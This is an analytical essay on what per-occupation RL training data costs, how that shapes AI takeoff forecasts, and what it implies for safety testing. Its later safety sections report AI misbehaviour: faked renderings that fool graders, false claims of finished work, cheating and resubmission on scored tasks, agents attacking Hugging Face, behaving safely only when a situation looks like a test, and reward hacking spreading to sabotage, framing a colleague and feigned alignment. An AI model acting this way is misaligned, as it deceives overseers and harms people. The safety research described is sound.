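In the July round, Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3%) and two and a half times as high as GPT-5.5 (6.3%), so the model matters as well. But Fable 5 had three times the budget of the others because its tokens cost more. A newer model may also have better pretraining, and its developer doesn't publish which training data and environments it bought, or from whom. Anthropic's November figures involve two more changes, a new model and a high effort setting.

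To measure how much purchased training material helps, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, only one of them on purchased design and video tasks, and then run both with the same tools and budget. Mercor's experiment with office tasks took roughly this form, but nobody has published a similar one for the Remote Labor Index.

The index does suggest that this training material would be expensive, mostly because of the scoring. The raw material is cheap. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for a finished project with its brief and input files, although fewer than half of the 550 projects initially collected passed the checks. But an evaluator takes an average of 11.4 minutes to judge one submission. Judging a group of 64 rollouts would therefore take about 12 hours, slightly longer than the median freelancer needed to do the project.

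Automatic judges are not yet a good substitute. The Center for AI Safety calibrated one on older agents, but it overestimated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold when tested on newer ones. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the 3D model and checking its geometry. A developer that used this judge in training would have rewarded the agent for the fakes.

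### An employer that wants to automate itself

Epoch AI is about as willing to use agents as any employer. Its staff study AI models for a living, and planning a research project or designing a chart requires no licence. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of the organisation's regular tasks and held them to the standard it expects of human work. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the rubric points on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the successors of those two, and none met the standard for employees.

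Epoch is only one small research organisation, and its tasks may be unusually hard. A model that earns 65% of the points could also save Epoch's staff a lot of time if a person finishes the work. Still, Epoch was eager to use AI and faced few outside obstacles, yet it found that models couldn't take over its tasks, as one would expect if they lack the necessary skills.

The trial also shows how missing skills can look like slow adoption. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on a benchmark. Scores then rise but use at work doesn't, and an observer may blame employers for adopting slowly. If training material resembles the tests more than the jobs, some of the apparent adoption lag comes from a lack of suitable training.

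Individuals have adopted AI very quickly. A March 2026 speech on the Australian Treasury's website gives estimates of 800 million to one billion weekly users of language models, and contrasts this with electricity, which required new factory layouts before it greatly raised productivity. Reluctance to try AI is therefore not much of an obstacle. But these users send billions of prompts a day, which is only a few per person, and asking a chatbot to improve an email is not handing over a job. The number of users is therefore little help in predicting how fast a bank could let agents run its lending department.

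### Programming and corporate law

Patel makes an exception for programming, where he agrees AI already provided a lot of value in 2025. Public code repositories gave AI developers plenty of programming material to train on. Public sets of corporate law examples, such as the legal part of Mercor's September 2026 collection, came later and are much smaller.

If missing skills are the main obstacle, agents should spread first in programming and then in law as developers buy more training material. But they would also spread first in programming if slow adoption were the main obstacle, because programmers need no licence and often choose their own tools. Their work is already in files that an agent can read, and a team can test a change before accepting it and undo it afterwards. A law firm has confidential papers, professional rules and clients who may sue. Agents' early success in programming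 is therefore poor evidence for P5, although people often cite it.

Slow adoption can also make training more expensive. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes their view that each round of AI progress has to wait until organisations have widely deployed the previous one. It mentions programming as a possible exception, because AI developers can improve coding skills in the lab. Deployment helps with programming too, as Cursor's training on its users' reactions shows. If law firms don't use agents, an AI developer gets no such feedback from lawyers and has to pay experts for it. This raises the fixed cost of training, and agents acquire the missing skills later.

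A comparison within law is fairer than the one with programming. An agent needs much the same knowledge to draft a memo for a supervising lawyer as to advise a client directly, but rules against AI legal advice apply mainly to direct advice. If better training material made agents common in drafting but not in direct advice, missing skills would have been the obstacle in drafting, and the rules would still be the obstacle in direct advice. If agents remained rare in drafting even though lawyers who tried them accepted their memos, the most likely cause would be firms' slowness to adopt them.

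## What the cost means for takeoff forecasts

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Takeoff forecasts may be about when AI systems will do most people's jobs or when they will do the research that produces better AI. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calls a system that can take over AI research a Superhuman AI Researcher, and one that could automate all white-collar work a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026).

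A fixed cost per occupation could delay the automation of most jobs by years, because developers would have to pay it hundreds of times. But it might barely delay the automation of AI research, which involves only a few occupations, all inside the companies that do the training.

The same person can therefore give very different dates for an intelligence explosion and for full automation. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil of Mechanize sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of the explosion above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027.

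### Covering 894 occupations

The O\*NET catalogue that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored has 894 occupations. If developers finished the training material for 50 of them each year, covering the whole list would take about 18 years. At $25 million per occupation, the budget in the payback examples, the work would cost $1.25 billion a year, a little more than Anthropic had discussed spending on environments.

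If the number finished doubles each year, developers finish 50 occupations in the first year, then 100, 200 and 400. They have finished 750 after four years, and they finish the other 144 about two months into the fifth.

Transfer shortens both times because each occupation needs less new material. In the last row of the table, transfer starts at zero and rises steadily to 90% as developers cover more occupations. This is more realistic than a constant share, since developers have no earlier material to reuse for the first occupation.

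| Share of the skill that transfers | 50 occupations' worth of material a year | Yearly amount doubles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 years | 4.2 years |
| Half | 8.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |
| Rises from 0 to 90% | 9.8 years | 3.4 years |

Uncertainty about how much training transfers between tasks shifts the forecast date by up to 16 years if developers build training data and environments at a constant pace, but by less than three years if that pace doubles every year. Forecasters who assume a constant pace therefore need to know how much training transfers.

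Whether the industry could keep doubling depends partly on labour. At 5,000 tasks per occupation and 10 hours per task, the first year takes 1,250 people working full-time. The fourth year takes 10,000 people and $10 billion. Large developers could find the money, and probably the experts, but they would also need eight times as many people who can spot a faulty verifier as in the first year, and vendors already struggle to supply them. Automated environment building would help most with this shortage.

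Measuring the delay by the time to cover the last occupation also overstates it for most workers. Developers would start with the occupations that have the highest total wages, and occupations vary widely in size. The United States has about 650 human resources specialists for every geographer. Some of the 894 occupations also consist almost entirely of physical work, for which software environments are little use. But finishing the training data and environments for an occupation doesn't automate it. The agents may learn only the tasks that employers have in common, and employers would still take time to adopt them.

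### AI research and the problem of judgment

Developers have most of what they need to train agents for their own work. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, optimists expect AI research to be the easiest stage to automate because code is verifiable and the experts are close at hand. A developer can also watch its agents fail in real research and write new tasks from those failures the same day. Even if AI research needed a hundred times the $25 million budget, the $2.5 billion total would be less than half of what Anthropic spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026.

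However, coding is only part of research. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that there is plenty of data on how to code but much less on good research taste. If RL continues to generalise poorly, developers may have to create training material for most parts of the research process, for example by recording researchers' screens. Forethought thinks this could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

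Research judgment is hard to check. A lab may have twenty ideas but only enough chips to test one in a large training run. It learns how that idea worked out, but not whether one of the others would have done better. John Schulman told Patel in September 2026 that models' weakest areas, including judgment and the ability to check their own work, hold them back in research. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make its user 100 times as productive.

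Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, addresses a similar objection from a reader, Cindy Wu, who wrote that finding a measure nobody can game is most of the work. He replies that AI research has good measures, including pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen), how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He expects real advances to show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to work for images too.

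This answers part of the objection. A lab can tell from a low loss that an experiment succeeded, but it has to run the experiment first, and practice requires many attempts. Patel says that his own small study of pretraining, described below, used between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 of computing. Sixty-four rollouts of a project that size could cost $6.4 million. An idea that works in small models may fail in large ones, so cheaper practice on small models would sometimes reward the wrong ideas. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* adds that automated research would by default concentrate on whatever is measurable.

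The cost per occupation therefore matters little to the research forecast, but the cost per attempt, most of which is for computing, could matter a lot.

### Patel's new forecast

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that developers' purchases of training material were a sign that human-level AI was not near, and he expected it to take a decade or two. Eleven months later he changed his mind, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he predicts that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He thinks AI will equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most.

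Some of his reasons concern what is happening inside the labs. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its own use of AI. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over one summer.

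Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has shown little ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want new concepts and understanding, while a lab mostly wants a recipe that trains a better model, even if nobody can explain it. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Persistent agents that know every neighbouring field might find many more ideas that people have missed.

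Patel still thinks models are worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. A year ago he also doubted that AI with narrow skills could work out how to make models learn as people do. But he now expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the resulting models to be as generally capable as people. If he is right, developers would never have to build training material for most occupations.

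The evidence from the labs is less solid than the evidence from mathematics. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. JS Denain of Epoch AI, who had interviewed environment builders with Barber, told Lambert (2026) in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* that the figures labs had published by September weren't very strong evidence of an imminent, self-sustaining acceleration.

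*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread its pseudonymous author still updates, offers a different explanation of Anthropic's speed-up. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained with RL to reason at length. Anthropic's scores did not show a similar change until late 2025. The speed-up that METR studied may therefore be the same benefit of RL, arriving a year later. If so, it is evidence that good training material is valuable, but only weak evidence on whether AI has begun to improve itself.

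### The Goodhart Singularity

Patel's forecast depends on AI research producing everything else, which Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues won't happen quickly. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to score better and better on tests of, say, running a company, without getting much better at running one.

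He starts by observing that models become good at what they practise. Mechanize has described an environment as one engineer's week of work to fix one observed failure, and he doubts that anyone will reach superintelligence by building environments at that pace. For most work, he says, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. Claude, for example, can write well about the board game Dominion but isn't much good at playing it. Programming is the exception because the code programmers leave behind is the work itself.

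Reed argues that more efficient learning wouldn't help if there is no relevant data. He thinks simulation wouldn't help either, because a model can't grade a task it doesn't yet understand. He notes that maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Simulators also can't contain information that doesn't exist until people act, such as which products customers will prefer once companies offer them. Reed concludes that superintelligence in most fields will have to wait until companies have deployed agents throughout the economy.

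Forethought agrees that trained models generalise badly but expects learning algorithms to generalise well. The AlphaZero algorithm, for example, can learn either chess or Go, although a network it trains on chess can't play Go. If automated researchers find an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person, developers would no longer need millions of examples for each job. Forethought suggests collecting about 300 years of experience per job by having 1,000 workers record their screens and wear cameras for four months. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

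Reed anticipates this reply and asks how researchers in a data centre could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without varied real problems. Forethought answers that they could develop the algorithm on some digital tasks, then test it on very different ones, such as the game World of Warcraft or specialised accounting software, and on a few real jobs. An algorithm that copes with all of these would probably cope with most office work.

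Reed's claim about zero data is too strong. A new employee also arrives with no record of how the employer works but learns it within months, and a system that learned equally well could do the same. But it would have to be at work to learn, so Reed's main conclusion, that progress outside the lab depends on deployment, still holds.

Their disagreement is then about how long deployment takes. Forethought's plan needs 894,000 volunteers across 894 occupations, including five of every seven American geographers. Companies may also refuse to share records that give them a competitive advantage. Forethought thinks developers could offer to use each company's data only in that company's agent, but concedes that this would slow learning. Forethought's estimate of one year seems too short for occupations where results take years to appear, because even a faster learner has to wait for them.

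### How a takeoff model handles data

Forethought has also published quantitative forecasts of an explosion driven only by better software. In these forecasts, whether progress accelerates depends on a parameter *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power.

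Once AI systems do the research, twice the efficiency means twice as much research per month. In a simple version of the model, the next doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one, and the AI systems work twice as fast. It therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2

times as long. With *r* = 1.2 the ratio is 0.89, so if one doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 10.7 and 9.5. With *r* = 0.6 the ratio is 1.59, and they take 19 and 30 months. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1.

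The model has no separate term for data and no list of occupations. It extrapolates past improvements in efficiency, whatever caused them, so "software progress" already includes better data. In its 2026 essay, Forethought identifies two problems that this hides. First, developers have so far improved data by drawing on what people already know, but they will have to create better data from scratch once models surpass the best people. Second, models will invent techniques that no textbook or blog post covers, and they may be worse at using these techniques because they need many examples to learn anything.

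Forethought expects each problem to slow the explosion but not end it. If every doubling took 50% longer, the sequence above would become 18, 16 and 14 months, so progress would still accelerate. Forethought thinks such problems are unlikely to make the explosion take more than twice as long. It considers a shortage of computing power more serious, because some improvements only work in larger training runs. If research progressed half as fast without larger runs, *r* would halve, for example from 1.2 to 0.6.

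This assumes the handicap stays constant. If each improvement in data is harder to find than the last, *r* itself falls. How far it could fall depends on how much of past progress came from data.

### Experiments on data and model design

Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, tried to measure this in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public collection of training text and one published language model design, including its optimiser and other training settings. They then trained small models using combinations of design and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

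At the largest computing budget tested, the 2025 text gave the same performance as the 2019 text with a twelfth of the computing power, a 12.0-fold gain. The 2025 design gave a 3.7-fold gain over the 2019 design. The gains overlapped: upgrading both together gave only about a 15-fold gain, less than the two separate gains multiplied.

Measured in doublings, data accounts for about two thirds of the two separate gains. If the same were true of all software progress, and data stopped improving, an *r* of 1.2 would fall to about 0.4 and the explosion would slow down from the start.

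That is a worst case, and the experiment is too small to support it. Its largest compute budget was 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and DeepSeek-R1's RL alone used about 60,000 times as many. Careful filtering probably helps small models more, because they have less capacity for useless text. Many design improvements also made huge training runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured in small runs.

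The newer data collections were mostly better selections from the same web pages, so experts didn't have to write anything new. Patel argues that machine learning researchers without other expertise did this work, so automated researchers could do it too. They could train a model on each version of the text and keep the better version. However, the supply of web pages is finite, and the experiment didn't test synthetic text. The experiment shows that data drove a lot of progress in small models, but forecasters can't infer from it whether expensive, expert-made data did.

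### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Cyc

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a similar question in 2008, when they debated whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into the design of minds might be enough for this. Hanson thought minds consist mostly of accumulated content, which takes many people a long time to build.

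Hanson admired Cyc, a project led by Douglas Lenat to give a computer common sense through a huge database of facts written by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes Hanson as saying Lenat had learned that "architecture is overrated" and that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarises a later version of Hanson's view. He sees intelligence as a collection of many tools, none fully general, and expects it to improve as industry does, through many small advances.

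*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts Cyc's prospects among the predictions that are now relatively easy to judge. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since language models overtook hand-written databases like Cyc by applying one general method to text that people had written for other reasons. But these models needed vast amounts of content, as Hanson would have expected, and developers now pay experts to add more of it one skill at a time.

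Takeoff forecasts depend largely on whether models can cheaply absorb the content they still lack or somebody has to build it. Hanson's view implies a slow takeoff only if most of that content has to be built. Workplace routines and professional judgment may fall in that category, but the successes in mathematics suggest that a model can learn a great deal by practising wherever it can check its own answers.

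### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. These figures help separate pretraining from everything that comes after it. OpenAI's chief scientist considers pretraining loss the key measure of AI progress. The company measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

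The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

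The earlier, flatter period is the most informative about training material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4's loss after almost three years, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from RL.

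Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how general this is by comparing openly released reasoning models with the same pretraining loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Roughly half of the best open models' progress therefore came from something other than lower loss. Environments can account for only part of that half, because it also includes fine-tuning and longer reasoning. Ivanov isn't sure that the result holds for the leading closed models.

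OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly since February 2026 without requiring new environments for each occupation. A better pretrained model succeeds more often on its first attempts at any job, so it may need fewer training tasks to become reliable. If pretraining loss continues to fall at this rate, the cost per occupation should fall faster than one would expect from vendors' prices.

The steep fall in OpenAI's curve may not continue. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, OpenAI was catching up, and the curve should flatten again. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that the sample was small. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published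 the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He stresses that loss doesn't depend on RL, so even a perfect loss curve would miss what environments contribute.

### Environments as part of the trend

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt considered whether much better environments would suddenly speed up AI progress. Some people had told him that labs had scaled up RL with poor environments, and that progress would jump once they bought good ones. In a post for Redwood Research, he answered that better environments were already part of the trend. A steady trend is the sum of many improvements, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and without these improvements the trend would have flattened.

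He applied this to several versions of the objection. If labs had only just begun to take environments seriously, he argued, they must have moved people from other projects that were nearly as useful. If they had been botching their largest training runs, fixing the mistakes would help at most as much as quadrupling their computing power, which he valued at about half a year of progress. He counted perhaps two advances in twenty years that clearly broke the trend: large-scale deep learning and, possibly, generative pretraining.

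His narrow claim has held up fairly well, since the clearest acceleration of 2026 is in pretraining, which doesn't use environments. His broader expectation of a reasonably steady pace has held up less well, because the trends in OpenAI's loss record and Anthropic's capability scores both bend sharply. If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic, RL caused one of those bends, but the gains from RL could have come from more computing or better algorithms as easily as from better environments.

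Greenblatt's reasoning also applies to costs. Developers made recent progress while paying experts, waiting for contractors and throwing away faulty tasks. Extending the trend already accounts for those expenses, so a forecaster should expect a further slowdown only if the cost of building training material rises faster than budgets. But the trend lines come from benchmarks, many of them in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and practice material is plentiful. They are much less useful for predicting when agents will be ready for geography.

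## What the cost means for safety work

The best use of safety researchers' limited time and money depends on how AI agents acquire their skills. Researchers can learn a lot from watching what training material developers build or buy if each kind of work requires its own, but much less if skills transfer broadly.

### If developers buy skills one by one

In this case, a model gets good at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, mainly because a developer trained it on that or on something close to it. Safety testers can therefore concentrate on the fields in which developers train their models, some of which are publicly known. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Google's model as one for coding, office work and cyber defence. Defenders and attackers both need to find the weak points in a network, so cyberattacks would be a high priority for testing. Barber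 and Denain mention a partnership in biology between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes laboratory software.

Purchases of training tasks would also give early warning. If 100 experts worked full time, they would need about three months to produce the 5,000 tasks budgeted for one occupation. An evaluator who heard of an order for thousands of virology tasks would have most of that time to prepare tests, and a government could ask what the tasks were for.

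At present, outsiders probably can't tell which fields a developer is building training tasks for. Barber and Denain say that one reason developers build environments in-house is to keep their training priorities confidential. Vendors don't always know how customers use what they buy, and a developer that generates its own environments doesn't need a vendor. Most of what outsiders hear is rumour. For example, *Anthropic has some alignment problems* quotes a writer who had heard from people in the data industry that Anthropic was pausing purchases from vendors. It would be more useful if developers told a regulator or an outside evaluator, in confidence, how many tasks they had in each field, including the ones they made themselves. They would not need to share the tasks.

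In this case, a developer can choose to leave a field out. A developer that acquires no training material on dangerous pathogens gives up little revenue, and its models stay unreliable at such work whatever else they learn. The cost also hinders criminals, who would need millions of dollars and many cooperative experts, though a government could afford it. The choice is harder in a field like network security, where useful and dangerous work overlap. One developer's decision to leave a field out also doesn't stop others from training models in it.

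However, an attacker may not need the reliability that P1 refers to. An employer would have no use for an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, but an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts, unnoticed and at little cost, has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers should therefore look for occasional successes even in fields where nobody has trained the model.

### If skills transfer broadly

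A model trained on tasks in law, accounting and programming could then turn out to be good at virology, even if its developer never acquired a virology task. Lists of the tasks a developer bought would give little warning of such abilities, and leaving a field out of training would do little to prevent them. Testers would have to examine every new model in fields that nobody trained it for. Developers would depend more on controlling how people use an ability once the model has it, for example by monitoring requests or restricting access.

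Testing is much cheaper than training. A test of 200 expert tasks at $2,000 each would cost $400,000, so tests in 50 fields would cost about $20 million, less than the $25 million budget for training an agent in one occupation. Each question would need several variants, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, because a single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

### A test that could tell the cases apart early

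Published scores can't show whether a model improved in a field through transfer or because its training covered that field along with many others. A developer can find out within one training run by keeping a few fields out of RL and testing the model in them before RL starts and at intervals during it. The tested versions all share the same pretraining, so any difference between them comes from RL.

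Suppose RL raises the average success rate from 40% to 70% in the fields the model practises. If the rate in the held-out fields rises from 20% to 23%, a tenth of that gain, purchases of training data and environments are still a good guide to what the model can do. If it rises from 20% to 44%, four fifths of that gain, testers should expect dangerous abilities even in fields where nobody bought training data or environments.

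The trend across models would be the most useful result. If that fraction went from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.5 over three models, evaluators would know to widen their tests before models became dangerous in a held-out field. The fields used for this measurement can be harmless. Geography would work, since developers have little commercial reason to train for it, and plant diseases might stand in for human ones.

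The developer would also have to keep these fields out of its fine-tuning data and automatically generated environments. That is hard to guarantee when models write the tasks, so an outside evaluator should search the training material for these fields.

### If AI research comes first

Developers may automate their own research years before they automate most other occupations. The most capable systems would then work inside AI companies, perhaps long before anyone else could use them, and tests done just before public release would come too late. Outsiders would learn little from tracking purchases of training material, because developers can have their own researchers build it.

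Outsiders therefore depend on what companies disclose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but finds that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Systems can also cause harm before release. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's experiments attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Redwood Research, which investigated the incident. Safety work would have to start with internal use, by testing a model before researchers use it, recording what it does in their work, and letting outsiders check how much of the research it does.

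In this case, the public also has less time to prepare. If developers cover 50 occupations a year, they will cover 150 of the 894, or about one in six, in three years. At that pace the other 744 would take about 15 more years, and governments might reasonably plan for gradual change over that period. But if automated researchers then find a way for models to learn as efficiently as people, the remaining occupations could follow much faster. Forethought guessed that this would take about a year for most work in competitive industries.

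The public would then have seen three fairly quiet years, as agents were trained for one occupation after another, and would have got a misleading impression of the pace of progress. Licensing rules and clinical trials would still delay some uses. Even so, governments would do better to time their preparations by progress inside the labs than by the number of jobs that agents already do.

### Why safety research may lag

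Faster AI research doesn't automatically mean faster safety research. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* explains why the difference matters. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Doing this for superintelligence may take a huge amount of difficult work. If takeoff is fast, that work has to happen very quickly, but human researchers are slow and scarce.

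Much safety work is also hard to score, which makes it hard to train agents to do it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with capabilities research, where a team can train a model, run a benchmark, change the training and try again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would misbehave when it could do serious damage, but they can't safely put it in that position. They study substitutes, such as honesty tests or deliberately misaligned small models, and have to judge what the results mean for the real model. If human judgement is systematically wrong about this, training agents to win human approval will teach them to make mistakes that people don't notice.

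Combining the evidence is another problem. Suppose five tests would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If all five rely on the same mistaken assumption, they could all miss it once in five. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by agents to have more errors in common than research by people, because the agents share weights and training data.

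Agents already do well on the parts of safety research that can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a separate program scored the resulting model on three to five benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models.

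Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, since the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning method was the best of about 150. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. Monitors detected cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

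These results suggest that safety research will speed up unevenly. If agents do half of it ten times as fast and people do the other half at the old pace, the whole takes 55% as long, which is less than a twofold speedup. Capabilities research could speed up far more if a larger share of it can be scored.

### Training environments for safety work

One proposal is to build training environments specifically for safety. Some would teach models to behave better. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes environments that provoke bad behaviour, in which a judging model lowers the reward of any rollout that shows it. Others would teach models to do safety research, for example by having them look for a flaw that the builder has hidden in an experiment.

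At $2,000 each, 5,000 such tasks would cost $10 million. Safety research is a small occupation, so a developer might never earn that back, but a foundation or a government could pay for it.

Critics object that many of these environments would simply make models more capable. A vendor could sell practice at searching an encyclopedia as a way to reduce false statements, when it mostly produces a better search agent. The strength of this objection depends on how broadly skills transfer. If developers have to buy skills one by one, practice at checking safety experiments gives models a skill they would otherwise lack and adds little to their other abilities. If skills transfer broadly, the objection is stronger because the same practice adds to general capability. But safety environments are also less necessary in that case, since models would probably acquire the skill without them.

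Some improvements help both safety and capabilities research. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* discusses John Wentworth's argument that the most likely route to disaster is "slop", meaning AI research that looks convincing but is wrong, rather than an AI that schemes against people. Everyone who uses AI for research would like less slop, but safety researchers would probably gain more from reducing it, because an error in capabilities research is more likely to show up on a benchmark.

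The other objection is that safety environments may only make models look safer. A company could remove embarrassing behaviour in familiar situations without fixing its cause, and the public would lose a warning of the problem. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which models learned to act safely in situations that looked like tests and unsafely in realistic ones.

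Supporters reply that everyday dishonesty hides the serious kind. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test with impossible coding tasks, in which GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. A monitor that flagged every such lie would go off constantly, but if models rarely lied, each lie would be worth investigating. A developer can also preserve the warning by training a second copy of the model without the safety environments and publishing how it behaves.

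Both replies hold only if the improvement is real, so whoever pays for a safety environment should test the trained model in situations that look quite different from that environment.

### Faulty environments and wider misconduct

Reward hacking wastes training, and it may also be a safety problem if a model that learns to cheat a verifier then behaves worse in other ways.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about some ways to cheat, either in its instructions or by training it on artificial documents that described them. Then they trained it with RL on real Anthropic coding environments where the cheats worked. After the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated tests by sabotaging safety research, cooperating with malicious people and pretending to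 share its developers' goals. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when a narrow fault spreads to general misconduct like this.

Three measures prevented cheating in training from leading to other misconduct: stopping the cheating, adding varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", in which the training instructions say that cheating is acceptable in this case. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheats, but this doesn't lead to other misconduct, perhaps because cheating with permission doesn't teach it to break rules.

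Later attempts to reproduce the result on open models have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one test, the model works for a trading firm and learns that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat from artificial documents framed a colleague in 65% of trials after one training run and 39% after another. Across all the tests, models trained this way had average misconduct rates of 5.7% to 12.8%. When the information about cheats came in the instructions instead, the worst models averaged 4.0% to 6.4%, and the largest model barely changed.

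*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clearer effect in a 70-billion-parameter model. The tests for its 103 programming problems were incorrect, so a model could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became broadly misaligned. Training on a repaired version of the problems avoided this, as did inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny then tried to protect a model before RL by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that present reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model adopted this view and defended it under questioning. After RL, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. So a model can give all the right answers about a belief and still respond to later training in the opposite way to what its developer intended.

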